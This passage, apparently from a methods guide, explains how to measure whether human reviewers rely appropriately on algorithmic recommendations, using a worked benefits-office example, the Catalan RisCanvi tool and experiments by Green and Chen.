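Neither figure means much alone, because an officer who always accepts the output scores 100% on correct switching and 0% on correct retention, and one who never accepts it scores the reverse. An officer who switches at random in three out of four disagreements would score about 75% and 25%. The two scores add up to about 100% whenever switching is unrelated to whether the output is right. The officers' scores add up to 120.8%, because they switched in 83.3% of disagreements when the algorithm was right and in 62.5% when it was wrong. The gap of 20.8 percentage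 points is a rough measure of their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. With only 100 disagreements, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 39 points.

The same calculation suggests a different interpretation of the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures. They had 199 people each judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Among those who got the advice without an explanation, correct switching was 29.59% and correct retention was 71.87%. People therefore switched in about 28% of the cases where the advice was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. They seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high retention as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. When the software highlighted the words behind its prediction, correct switching rose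 to 38.87% while correct retention fell only slightly, to 69.45%. That is better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong, although the rise in switching was only just statistically significant.

An intervention can also improve one measure and worsen the other, so reporting only one can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised correct switching compared with explanations based on features of the case (by 0.3% to 32.9%, a 99% interval), but lowered correct retention compared with no explanation (by 1.0% to 24.6%, a 95% interval).

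To calculate accuracy, the office also needs to know how many of the 300 agreements were right. Here it was 270.

- Officers alone: (270 + 40) / 400 = 77.5%
- Algorithm alone: (270 + 60) / 400 = 82.5%
- Final decisions: (270 + 50 + 15) / 400 = 83.75%

The final decisions are more accurate than either the officers or the algorithm alone, which is the standard Schemmer and colleagues set for calling reliance "appropriate", though their own participants did not meet it. The evidence for the lead over the algorithm is weak. The final decisions differ from the algorithm's only in the 25 overrides, of which 15 were right and 10 were wrong, and tossing a coin 25 times would give a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. The evidence for a gain over the officers' unaided work is much stronger. That gain comes from the 75 switches, of which 50 corrected a mistake and 25 introduced one, and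 chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests a more demanding comparison, with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's. If all we know is that the officer and the algorithm disagree, the best policy is to side with the algorithm every time, which gives 60 right answers in the 100 disagreements. The officers, who also had the file, got 65. Perfect choices would have given 100 and raised overall accuracy to 92.5%, so the officers missed most of the possible gain from having two opinions.

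### Several rates called overreliance

Researchers who measure overreliance divide by different totals. The algorithm was wrong in 70 of the 400 files. The officers had made the same mistake on their own in 30 of those files and had initially been right in the other 40.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that match the final decision | (30 + 25) / 70 | 78.6% |
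| Right first answers given up for a wrong output, among disagreements where the output was wrong | 25 / 40 | 62.5% |
| Right first answers given up for a wrong output, among all disagreements | 25 / 100 | 25% |

The first version follows *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which defines overreliance as how often people agree with an AI when it is incorrect. The second is 100% minus correct retention. The third is the formula for overreliance in Raees and Papangelis's review. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as "overreliance fell to 25%" in one study and "overreliance was 79%" in another.

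For a decision-first test, the second version is the most informative. The first attributes to the algorithm 30 errors that the officers made before they saw its output. In output-first review, though, the first version is the only one anyone can calculate, because the officers give no answers before seeing the output.

Some studies report the complement, the share of wrong outputs that people override, which is 15 / 70, or 21.4%, in the example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the explanations could have made people somewhat worse or better at overriding errors.

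The under-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. The officers rejected a correct output in 10 files. That is 3% of the 330 files in which the algorithm was correct, 10% of all disagreements, or 16.7% of the disagreements in which the algorithm was correct.

### Comparing the two orders

While the test was running, a computer randomly assigned another 400 comparable files to output-first review. The officers overrode the algorithm in 8 of them, or 2%. There are no unaided decisions for those files, but because the assignment was random, the manager can expect about the same rate of unaided disagreement, 25%, or roughly 100 files. She can then calculate how much of that disagreement survived in each order:

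surviving share = override rate / unaided disagreement rate

- Decision-first: 6.25% / 25% = 25%
- Output-first: 2% / 25% = 8%

A quarter of the officers' disagreement with the algorithm reached the final decision when they decided first, compared with about a twelfth of the expected disagreement when they saw the output first.

Each figure needs a confidence interval. For a share *p* observed in *n* cases, the Wilson interval works well even when *p* is small:

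(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The output-first surviving share needs a different method because it is one uncertain rate divided by another, and the two rates come from separate groups of files. The standard error of its logarithm is √((1 − 0.02)/8 + (1 − 0.25)/100), or about 0.36. The ends of the interval are 8% divided by and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.36), or about 2.03.

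| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided disagreement rate | 25% | 21.0% to 29.5% |
| Override rate, decision-first | 6.25% | 4.3% to 9.1% |
| Override rate, output-first | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Surviving share, decision-first | 25% | 17.5% to 34.3% |
| Surviving share, output-first | 8% | 3.9% to 16.2% |
| Correct switching | 83.3% | 72.0% to 90.7% |
| Correct retention | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |

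The two surviving shares have the same denominator, so their ratio is the same as the ratio of the override rates, about 3.1 to 1. If the manager doubts that the second group would have disagreed in exactly 25% of files, she can leave out the surviving shares and report the difference between the override rates, which is 4.25 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 7.0.

These intervals assume that the files are independent. Suppose instead that each group consists of ten officers with 40 files each, that no officer works in both orders, and that decisions by the same officer have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 4.9, and the interval for the difference widens to between −1.8 and 10.3 points. Because this interval includes zero, the office could no longer rule out that the order made no difference.

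The comparison also doesn't show which order led to better decisions. If the algorithm was right in 82.5% of the output-first files too, the final accuracy there lies between 80.5%, if all eight overrides were mistakes, and 84.5%, if all eight were right. The decision-first group's 83.75% falls inside that range, so someone has to check the eight files to find out which group did better.

### When the answers are numbers

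Some assessors give a score instead of a yes or no. For them the usual measure is the weight of advice, which shows how far a person moves from her first answer towards the output:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (output − first)

If an officer first rates a household's risk at 40, sees the algorithm's 80 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the algorithm's score. A weight of 0 means she ignored the output, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The switch rate is a special case of this measure. If "don't investigate" is coded as 0 and "investigate" as 1, every disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average weight over the 100 disagreements is the switch rate, 0.75.

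People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If two estimates are independent and equally good, moving about halfway makes sense. An office therefore can't treat a low weight by itself as a sign of sound judgement.

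An average can also describe behaviour that never occurs. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) point out that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from a person who keeps her answer 70% of the time and adopts the advice completely the other 30%. They cite Soll and Larrick, who found that weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of coloured dots on a screen, each making enough estimates to be studied individually. The researchers plotted how far each person moved against how far the advice lay from that person's first estimate. Some people gave distant advice more weight and others gave it less, but plain averaging was the most common pattern. The benefits office could make the same plot for each officer.

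The formula breaks down when the first answer equals the output, because the denominator is zero. It also gives wild results when the two are close. An officer who moves from 78 to 82 after seeing an 80 has a weight of 2, although she changed her score by only four points. Researchers deal with such cases in different ways:

- *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated undefined weights (0.67% of observations) as missing and moved weights outside the range of 0 to 1 (2.67%) to the nearer end.
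- *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed the roughly 3% of cases in which the final answer fell outside the range between the first answer and the advice.
- Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, excluded cases in which the two starting figures were less than 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of how to treat a weight above 1 can change the average a lot in a small test. If four files have weights of 0, 0.25, 1 and 2, the plain average is 0.81. Reducing the 2 to 1 gives 0.56, and removing that file gives 0.42. The office should choose its rule before it sees the data.

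Some studies, such as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use absolute differences, which don't show whether a person moved toward the algorithm's number or away from it. If an officer goes from 40 to 30 after seeing an 80, the signed formula gives −0.25, but the absolute version gives +0.25, as though she had followed the advice. The signed version is safer in an office where some people distrust the algorithm.

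The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the decision changed. With a cut-off of 70, an officer who moves from 40 to 65 after seeing an 80 has a weight of 0.63 but still doesn't investigate. A colleague who moves from 68 to 71 after seeing the same score has a weight of 0.25 but opens an investigation. When scores lead to decisions, the office should report the switch rate as well.

Green and Chen also adapted the formula to people who see the output from the start. They replaced the missing first answer with the average prediction for the same case by people who never saw the output. Suppose unaided officers rate a household at 40 on average, the algorithm gives it 80, and an officer who sees the 80 first gives it 70. The formula gives an influence of 0.75. But if she would have said 65 on her own, the output moved her only a third of the way from her own rating to the algorithm's.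 With this version, only averages over many files and officers are worth reporting.

### Which measures need a reference answer

An office can calculate about half of these measures from its own records. The others require someone to establish what the right answer was.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided disagreement rate | disagreements / all files | 25% | No |
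| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.375 | No |
| Switch rate | switches / disagreements | 75% | No |
| Override rate | final decisions that differ from the output / all files | 6.25% | No |
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (output − first) | 0.75, from coded decisions | No |
| Correct switching | switches to a right output / disagreements with a right output | 83.3% | Yes, for disagreements |
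| Correct retention | right answers kept / disagreements with a wrong output | 37.5% | Yes, for disagreements |
| Accuracy | right decisions / all files | 83.75% | Yes, for all files or a random sample |

Checking the 100 disagreements is enough to show which was most accurate: the officers, the algorithm or the final decisions. All three gave the same answers in the other 300 files, so those files can't affect the ranking. To estimate how accurate each was, the office also needs to check a random sample of the 300 agreements. If 54 of 60 sampled agreements turn out to be right, the estimated accuracy for the agreements is 90%, with an interval from 80% to 95%.

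### How to establish a reference answer

Reference answers are most certain when someone has made up the cases. Schemmer and colleagues used 400 genuine hotel reviews and 400 fakes that crowd workers had written to order, so nobody had to judge afterwards which were which. A benefits office could similarly write case files and decide what income each household is hiding. But the designer also decides how often the algorithm is wrong. The model in the hotel experiment was right 86% of the time, but the researchers needed plenty of errors to measure retention, so they chose reviews such that participants saw it fail on half of them. Accuracy and override rates from such a mixture are poor estimates of the rates in an ordinary week.

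Another source is what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid the loan, but these outcomes often exist only for people who received a particular decision. Green and Chen cut their records of 151,461 people arrested for felonies to 47,141, partly because they could use only defendants whom a court had released before trial. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed the court date. The loan data had the same gap, since a rejected applicant has no loan to default on. In the benefits office, outcomes exist only for households that someone investigated. If the office investigates only the files flagged in the final decision, it learns nothing about the 240 files that neither the officers nor the algorithm flagged, and it misses every case where an officer wrongly gave up her suspicion after seeing a low score.

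Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A careful lender can approve a sound application and see the borrower lose his job a month later. Luck tends to even out over hundreds of cases, but a single bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable given the information in the file.

For many administrative decisions, the most practical source is an expert panel. At least two experienced assessors from outside the test read each file independently, with plenty of time, and a third settles any differences. None of them should see the algorithm's output or the officers' decisions. The office should mix agreements with disagreements so that the assessors can't assume every file is contentious. It should also report how often the assessors differed.

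Hiding the algorithm's output from the panel is essential because the panel can be anchored too. Suppose the panel members see the algorithm's scores and wrongly side with it in 10 of the 25 files where the officers had given up a right answer. The algorithm would then be counted as right in 70 disagreements, with 60 correct switches, and the officers as right in 30, with 15 correct answers kept. Correct retention would rise from 37.5% to 50%, and final accuracy from 83.75% to 86.25%, only because the panel had made the same mistakes as the officers.

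Some questions have no single right answer. Bailey and colleagues distinguish estimates with one correct value, such as the distance between two cities, from subjective ones, such as how good a service was. Raees and Papangelis note that text and other material from generative AI often has no fixed correct version. Benefits files can involve similar questions, such as whether a family's circumstances justify an exception. If the panel can't settle a file, the office should still count it in the disagreement, switch and override rates, which don't depend on a right answer. It should leave the file out of the other measures and report how many files it left out.

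## What agreement and disagreement do and do not show

In the 400-file test, the benefits officers disagreed with the algorithm in 25% of files before they saw its output and in 6.25% afterwards. Their manager wants to know whether they review cases properly. That involves three separate questions: whether the files leave room for judgement, whether the officers exercise judgement, and whether doing so improves their decisions.

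Reviewers can have room for judgement without using it, and can use it without improving on the algorithm. Suppose the rules let officers waive a repayment in cases of hardship. One officer never grants a waiver because she fears her manager, so she isn't using her judgement. A colleague who grants waivers to people who write politely is using hers, but her decisions are probably worse than the algorithm's.

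When officers disagree with the algorithm before seeing its output, that is evidence of room for judgement, though an officer can also disagree by misreading a file that allows only one answer. Disagreement that remains after officers see the output is evidence that they use that room. Neither rate of disagreement can show whether decisions improve, because that requires comparing them with reference answers.

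### Rival explanations for the same two rates

Suppose officers disagree with the algorithm in 3% of files when they work alone, and override it in 3% in ordinary work. Both rates may be low because the cases are easy. If nineteen households in twenty have a steady salary and matching documents, any competent officer or decent model will pass them. A fixed income limit may settle most files. Or the officers may have worked with the algorithm for so long that they now read files the way it scores them. They could also be rubber-stamping in ordinary work, since an officer who would have agreed anyway could stop reading the files and her override rate would barely change. That would harm the few households whose files needed to be read.

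If officers disagree with the algorithm in 25% of files when they decide alone, but override it in only 2% when they can see its output, rubber-stamping becomes a much more serious possibility. The officers can evidently reach their own view, yet most of their disagreement disappears once they see the algorithm's answer. Fear of punishment could have the same effect, as in the Polish employment offices. But the officers may also have learned that the algorithm is usually right when they differ from it, or their first answers may have been careless.

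An officer who disagrees with the algorithm in 25% of cases before seeing its output, and overrides it in 20%, may be judging independently, but an aversion to the algorithm or an attachment to her first answer could produce the same rates. Outside pressure can also lead people to override an algorithm. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells its assessors not to decide for the policyholder too often. If they reject generous outputs for that reason, a high override rate reflects the insurer's financial interests.

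An override rate above the unaided disagreement rate, say 12% against 3%, is odd. Either the two rates come from different kinds of file, or officers are abandoning answers that matched the algorithm's. They may have good reason, for example if the on-screen explanation shows that the algorithm misread a payslip, or if the household phones with new information. An officer who strongly distrusts the algorithm might also start to doubt her own answer because the algorithm gave the same one.

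The manager can look for further evidence to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the manager would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Easy cases | Assessors who have never used the algorithm reach the same answers, and quickly |
| Rules that leave no choice | Officers can name the provision that settles the file |
| Absorbed habits | New staff disagree with the algorithm more than experienced officers do |
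| Rubber-stamping | Reading times collapse when the output comes first, and planted errors get through |
| Sensible deference | The algorithm is right in most disagreements, and officers still catch obvious planted errors |
| Aversion to the algorithm | Officers reject right and wrong outputs alike, but accept the same advice when it comes from a colleague |

### How often would two officers disagree with each other?

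Suppose two officers independently read the same files and reach different decisions in 18% of them. Their 25% rate of disagreement with the algorithm is then less striking, because we would expect a rate of 18% even if a colleague took the algorithm's place.

A simple model shows how much of the 25% could be noise, or variation that depends on who reads the file and when. Suppose each file has a usual answer, the one most officers would give, and each officer independently departs from it in 10% of files because she is tired or overlooks something. Two officers then disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of files. An algorithm that always gave the usual answer would still differ from any single officer in 10%. An algorithm that differs from her in 25% must depart from the usual answer in about 19% of files. On these assumptions, about a third of the 100 disagreements in the test are slips by the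 officer. In the other two thirds, most of her colleagues would also have rejected the output.

The office can check this by giving the 100 disputed files to a second officer, mixed with undisputed ones, without showing her the first officer's answers or the algorithm's. The model predicts that her answer will match the first officer's rather than the algorithm's in about 64 of the disputed files. If all the disagreements were slips, that would happen in about 10.

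The comparison between officers needs enough files to be useful. If the 18% comes from 100 files, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 27%, so the office can't yet say that its officers agree with each other more than they agree with the algorithm.

Disagreement between officers is not always noise. Two officers may decide a hardship waiver differently for defensible reasons, in which case the file does leave room for judgement. If one of them missed a payslip, it may not. The manager has to read their reasons to tell which happened. She can also give an officer the same file again after a few months. A different decision without new information is noise, but an officer who is stricter than her colleagues both times has a settled view.

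### When it makes sense to defer

Suppose an officer knows only that she and the algorithm disagree. Call the algorithm's accuracy *a* and her own accuracy *h*, and assume that their errors are independent. In a yes/no case they can disagree in two ways. The algorithm is right and she is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and she is right and the algorithm is wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*). The algorithm's chance of being right in a disagreement is therefore

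*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With the accuracies from the 400-file test, this is 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.136), or about 58%. The table gives the result for other accuracies. In every row, the officer and the algorithm would disagree on about 32% of files.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Officer's accuracy | Algorithm is right in |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 89% of disagreements |
| 82.5% | 77.5% | 58% of disagreements |
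| 80% | 80% | 50% of disagreements |
| 70% | 95% | 11% of disagreements |

The same unaided disagreement rate can therefore occur in an office where officers should nearly always defer to the algorithm and in one where they should nearly always keep their own decisions. At 89%, an officer who always switches to the algorithm's answer makes fewer mistakes than one who sometimes keeps her own, unless the second officer can tell when the algorithm is wrong. An officer who always switches would have an override rate of zero. An officer who never opened a file would have the same override rate and the same accuracy, so even if deferring this often is sensible, it raises the question of why the office needs officers to read the files.

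Errors are rarely independent, because the officer and the algorithm use much of the same information. In the 400-file test both were wrong in 30 files, while independent errors would have produced about 16. The office can drop the assumption if it has measured the unaided disagreement rate, *d*. The two kinds of disagreement add up to *d*, and the difference between them is *a* − *h*, so the algorithm is right in a share of disagreements equal to

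1/2 + (*a* − *h*) / 2*d*

For the test, that is 0.5 + 0.05 / 0.5 = 60%, which matches the 60 files in which the algorithm was right.

An officer usually knows more than that she and the algorithm disagree. Suppose she has found a court order that explains both changes of address, and that she is right in 95% of files where she has evidence this clear. If the algorithm's accuracy on those files is still 82.5%, its chance of being right when the two disagree drops to about 20%. She should keep her answer, even though she is less accurate than the algorithm on average.

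The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. If an unjustified investigation does three times as much harm as a missed fraud, the officer should investigate only when the chance of fraud is above 75%. If the algorithm recommends an investigation and has a 58% chance of being right, she should refuse. The office should also calculate the algorithm's chance of being right separately for the files it flags and the files it passes, since it may be much more reliable for one group than the other.

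### Keeping the right answers

In the 400-file test, the officers kept their own answer in 37.5% of the disagreements where they were right and 16.7% of those where they were wrong. This gap is better evidence of real review than either rate in the earlier comparison. An officer needs some information about which answers are right to keep right answers more often than wrong ones, beyond what chance would produce.

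That information needn't come from another look at the file. Suppose 50 of the 100 disagreements have scores far from the cut-off, and the algorithm is right in 40 of them. The other 50 have scores close to the cut-off, and the algorithm is right in only 20. An officer accepts the algorithm's answer when the score is far from the cut-off and keeps her own when it is close. She keeps 30 of her 40 right answers, or 75%, and 20 of her 60 wrong ones, or 33%. The gap between those two rates is twice as large as the one in the test, even though she never reopened a file after seeing the output.

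Her rule is quite good, but a computer could apply it. The manager can detect it by calculating the gap separately for extreme and borderline scores. This officer has no gap within either group, because she keeps nothing in one and everything in the other. If an officer still has a gap within each group, she is probably drawing on the file, or at least on how sure she was after first reading it.

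The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the officer failed to review the files. The officer may examine each disputed file carefully and still be unable to tell which judgment is right, because the file doesn't contain the answer.

### RisCanvi and the 3.2% figure

RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, shows how little can be concluded from an override rate alone. Staff record information about a prisoner, and a validator decides which risk factors are present, out of 10 in the short version or 43 in the complete one. The software then gives a level for each of five risks, including violent reoffending and self-harm. Staff can change a level they think is wrong, and they use the results when considering temporary leave or parole.

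Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) write in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, which they take as a sign of excessive compliance. They credit the figure to a 2021 publication by Saura and Aragó, but don't give the number of assessments behind it or define disagreement. Jordi Camps, who headed the justice department's rehabilitation service, gave a similar estimate in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He said the validators' result matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate makes a disagreement rate of a few per cent believable, but it is a round number rather than a count.

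No newer count of staff overrides seems to be public. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, has a table of "discrepancies" ranging from 0.32% to 7.99%, but these are differences between the algorithm's recorded output and Dribia's own reconstruction of the algorithm, not staff overrides. The algorithm may also have changed since the 3.2% count. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government would update it that year.

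If the 3.2% counts whole assessments, staff changed something in 3.2% of them, but if it counts individual risk levels, and each assessment produces five, the share of assessments changed could be as high as 16%.

Many of the cases may have been easy. Dribia analysed more than 220,000 assessments and found that most came out as low risk for every type of behaviour. Only 0.58% were followed by a recorded breach of sentence within six months, and 1.61% by self-directed violence. With outcomes this rare, even a validator who reads every file carefully will usually agree that the risk is low.

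The staff and the algorithm may also rely on similar assumptions. For three of the five risks, the software adds up weights that experts chose in 2010. Professionals with similar training may have agreed with those weights from the start, and those who have used the software for a decade have had time to adopt them.

It is harder to say whether deference would be sensible. Agudo and colleagues contrast the low override rate with RisCanvi's positive predictive value, the share of people in the risk group it identified who went on to reoffend, which was only 18%. AlgorithmWatch reports a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57% from the same official data, counting medium and high risk together. These three figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. People rated medium or high risk were therefore more likely than average to reoffend, and about 95% of those rated low risk did not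 reoffend. The 18% figure is a strong reason not to treat a high rating as a prediction that someone will reoffend, but a validator can't use it to work out which ratings to change.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The Eticas Foundation reports the Catalan authorities' claim that the reliability of predictions rose from 67% with clinical judgement alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. If we treat 75% as the algorithm's own accuracy, which is generous to the claim, the formula for independent errors implies that the algorithm is right in about 60% of disagreements. A 2024 research summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, describes the tool as comparable in accuracy to human experts, which would lower that share to about 50%. Always deferring to the algorithm would then leave staff's average accuracy unchanged.

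Members of the prison teams told Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, that the results sometimes didn't match their view of a prisoner. Most said that nobody usually corrected the result. Some thought it didn't matter much, and others saw no reason to change a risk level if the information behind it was correct. A psychologist said that staff could neither explain nor challenge the results because they didn't know how the algorithm weighted the factors. One validator admitted that she rated the factors alone because she had no time to do it with the team, as the manual requires. The department's classification service thought staff made too few corrections.

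Those interviews support the suspicion of rubber-stamping, but they also describe human influence that an override rate would not count. When one validator disagrees with a result, she first checks whether changing the recorded evidence or the factor ratings would alter it. She overrides the level directly only if that fails. Dribia's scoring example shows how easily this could work. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and few financial resources scores 2 points for the risk of violence in prison, and the cut-off for high risk is 5. If the validator decides that he also has a drug problem, he gains 3 points and reaches the cut-off, so the output matches her opinion without a recorded override.

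Staff can also leave a rating unchanged but not follow what it seems to recommend. They told Alemán Aróstegui that they could support temporary leave for a prisoner with a high rating if they had a plan to manage the risk. An educator added that a high rating still made him hesitate, because people would blame the team if something went wrong. One judge reasoned that because staff can lower a rating, a high one they leave in place must count for something, even alongside a favourable report. If the team disagrees with a high rating but never records the disagreement, the rating could therefore count against the prisoner.

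Some corrections have little to do with accuracy. One validator said she raised low ratings for people convicted of sexual offences so that the team could assign them to intensive treatment programmes. Each change would count as an override, even though she may have agreed with the algorithm about the risk.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that RisCanvi and the Spanish police tool VioGén have led professionals to set aside their own judgement, partly because their institutions reward caution. He relies on legislation, technical evaluations and institutional documents, which can't show what staff would have decided without the tools. To find out, the Catalan prisons could have teams record their own level for each risk before filling in the 43 factors the software uses, since an experienced validator could guess its result from those. An override rate of 3.2% would look unremarkable if the teams'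 levels differed from RisCanvi's in 4% of cases, but if they differed in 30%, the prisons would have to explain why most of those disagreements didn't lead to overrides.

### What assessors add

The best argument for human review is that an assessor can have information the model lacks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a delivery company whose algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. A human assessor reads the complaint and can see when it is so vague that the customer may only want to harass the delivery person. The authority also notes that when an online form replaces a conversation in a family's home, it can miss information that the form has no box for. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sets out the wider case for discretion, which is that public policies have ambiguous and conflicting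 goals and officials need to adapt them to situations nobody foresaw.

An assessor with such information can be valuable even if she is less accurate than the algorithm overall. Suppose 10 of the 400 benefits files have an empty address field because the household's address is protected, and the algorithm gets all 10 wrong. An officer who corrects those 10 and accepts every other output raises accuracy from 82.5% to 85%. Her override rate is 2.5%, lower than the one reported for RisCanvi. The officers in the test made 25 overrides and reached only 83.75%.

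Expertise also seems to help. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), which used a tool based on RisCanvi, participants recruited for their relevant background predicted reoffending more accurately than crowd workers doing the same task. But this comparison is between groups of people, so it doesn't show that the experts could add anything to the algorithm's predictions.

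The case against overrides is that most of them may not depend on special knowledge. If officers override 10% of all files for reasons unrelated to whether the output is right, accuracy falls from 82.5% to 76%. Two families with the same circumstances can also get different decisions depending on who opens the file. Green, who is critical of government algorithms, acknowledges evidence that they can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He also notes that people feel uneasy when a decision about them depends on the morality of an individual official.

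This objection is serious, but removing the human override would not always remove the inconsistency. Professionals told Alemán Aróstegui that RisCanvi could give completely different results depending on who filled it in. When a prisoner moved to another team, the new staff sometimes changed the recorded evidence because they interpreted a risk factor differently, even though the facts were up to date. The software applies the same weights every time, but the information it receives varies with the assessor. The argument from consistency is much stronger for an algorithm that takes its data directly from payroll records.

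An office can examine its officers' overrides to find out whether they add knowledge or noise. If officers are adding knowledge, their overrides should cluster around gaps they can name, such as protected addresses, and a second officer who reads the same file blind should usually reach the same answer. If the overrides depend on which officer reads the file rather than on what it contains, the officers are probably adding noise. Once officers have identified a gap, the office may be able to fix it in the algorithm. Officers would then have less to correct, so their override rate would fall as a result of successful review.

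## Experiments on whether deciding first changes the final decision

An algorithm's output can still change an assessor's final decision when she decides before seeing it. If the benefits officer enters "don't investigate", sees a score of 87 and changes her answer, the household faces the same investigation as if she had seen the score from the start. To test whether deciding first changes the final decision, experimenters have to randomly assign some people to decide before seeing the output and others to see it from the start, then compare the two groups' final answers. Several experiments that researchers cite as evidence instead pool deciding first with other forcing steps, or compare one group's first answers with another group's later ones.

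### Early experiments with risk scores

Anchoring is the main reason to expect the order to matter. In an experiment with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, researchers showed two groups of online workers the same 40 defendants. One group saw scores three points below the real ones and the other saw scores three points above, within the limits of the scale. The low-score group's own ratings averaged 3.88 and the high-score group's averaged 5.96, a difference of about two points when the displayed scores differed by up to six.

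The same researchers found that the real scores didn't make people more accurate. Workers who read only the defendants' profiles predicted correctly 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who also saw the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. These experiments give a reason to delay showing the score, but they don't test whether delaying it helps, because everyone who saw a score saw it together with the profile.

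In 2019, Green and Chen tested whether deciding first changes the final decision. They had 1,156 people predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial, and 732 predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six conditions. In one condition, the algorithm's prediction appeared beside the case. In another, people made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. Each prediction earned a score of 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so a 30% risk for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

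| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Output shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Deciding first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Deciding first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who decided first made the most accurate final predictions of any group in both settings, but they beat people who saw the output with the case by only 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for borrowers. The p-values of 0.041 and 0.019 are modest evidence in a study with this many conditions, though finding the same pattern in two different tasks makes chance a less likely explanation. In both tasks, people would still have scored higher by copying the algorithm every time.

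The first predictions are more surprising, because people made them without the output for that case, just as the group with no algorithm did, yet scored much better. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since participants saw the algorithm's prediction after each case and could learn from it. First predictions improved gradually over the 40 cases for defendants, and jumped after the first case for borrowers. They already showed about 70% of the final improvement over the group with no algorithm for defendants (0.022 of 0.032) and 75% for borrowers (0.042 of 0.056). Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning how the algorithm scores cases rather than from seeing its output for the case at hand.

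That complicates using the procedure as a test. If the benefits office reveals the score after every file, the officer makes her fortieth "unaided" decision after seeing how the algorithm scored the previous 39 files. Her disagreement rate may fall during the test just because she has learned how the algorithm scores files. The manager can avoid this by collecting first decisions on the whole batch before revealing any scores, but the officer will then have to reopen files she read days ago.

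Deciding first didn't help people tell good outputs from bad ones. In both settings, participants who decided first relied no more on the algorithm when its predictions were better. They also tended to rate its accuracy lower when they had seen it perform well. Among those predicting loans, more confident participants were less accurate.

The results on race were more encouraging. When people saw the output with the case, their departures from the algorithm's estimate were 2.3 percentage points harsher for black defendants than for white ones. Among people who decided first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger improvement in how strongly the algorithm influenced people to raise their predictions. The difference in this influence between black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07. But only the decision-first group made predictions before seeing the output, so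 the influence was measured differently for the others, and some of the fall may come from the change in method. The gap in departures was measured the same way for everyone, so it is better evidence.

These participants had little information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used five facts about each defendant, and participants saw those five plus race and gender. For loans, they saw exactly what the algorithm used. A benefits officer with a whole file may have better reasons to keep her first answer.

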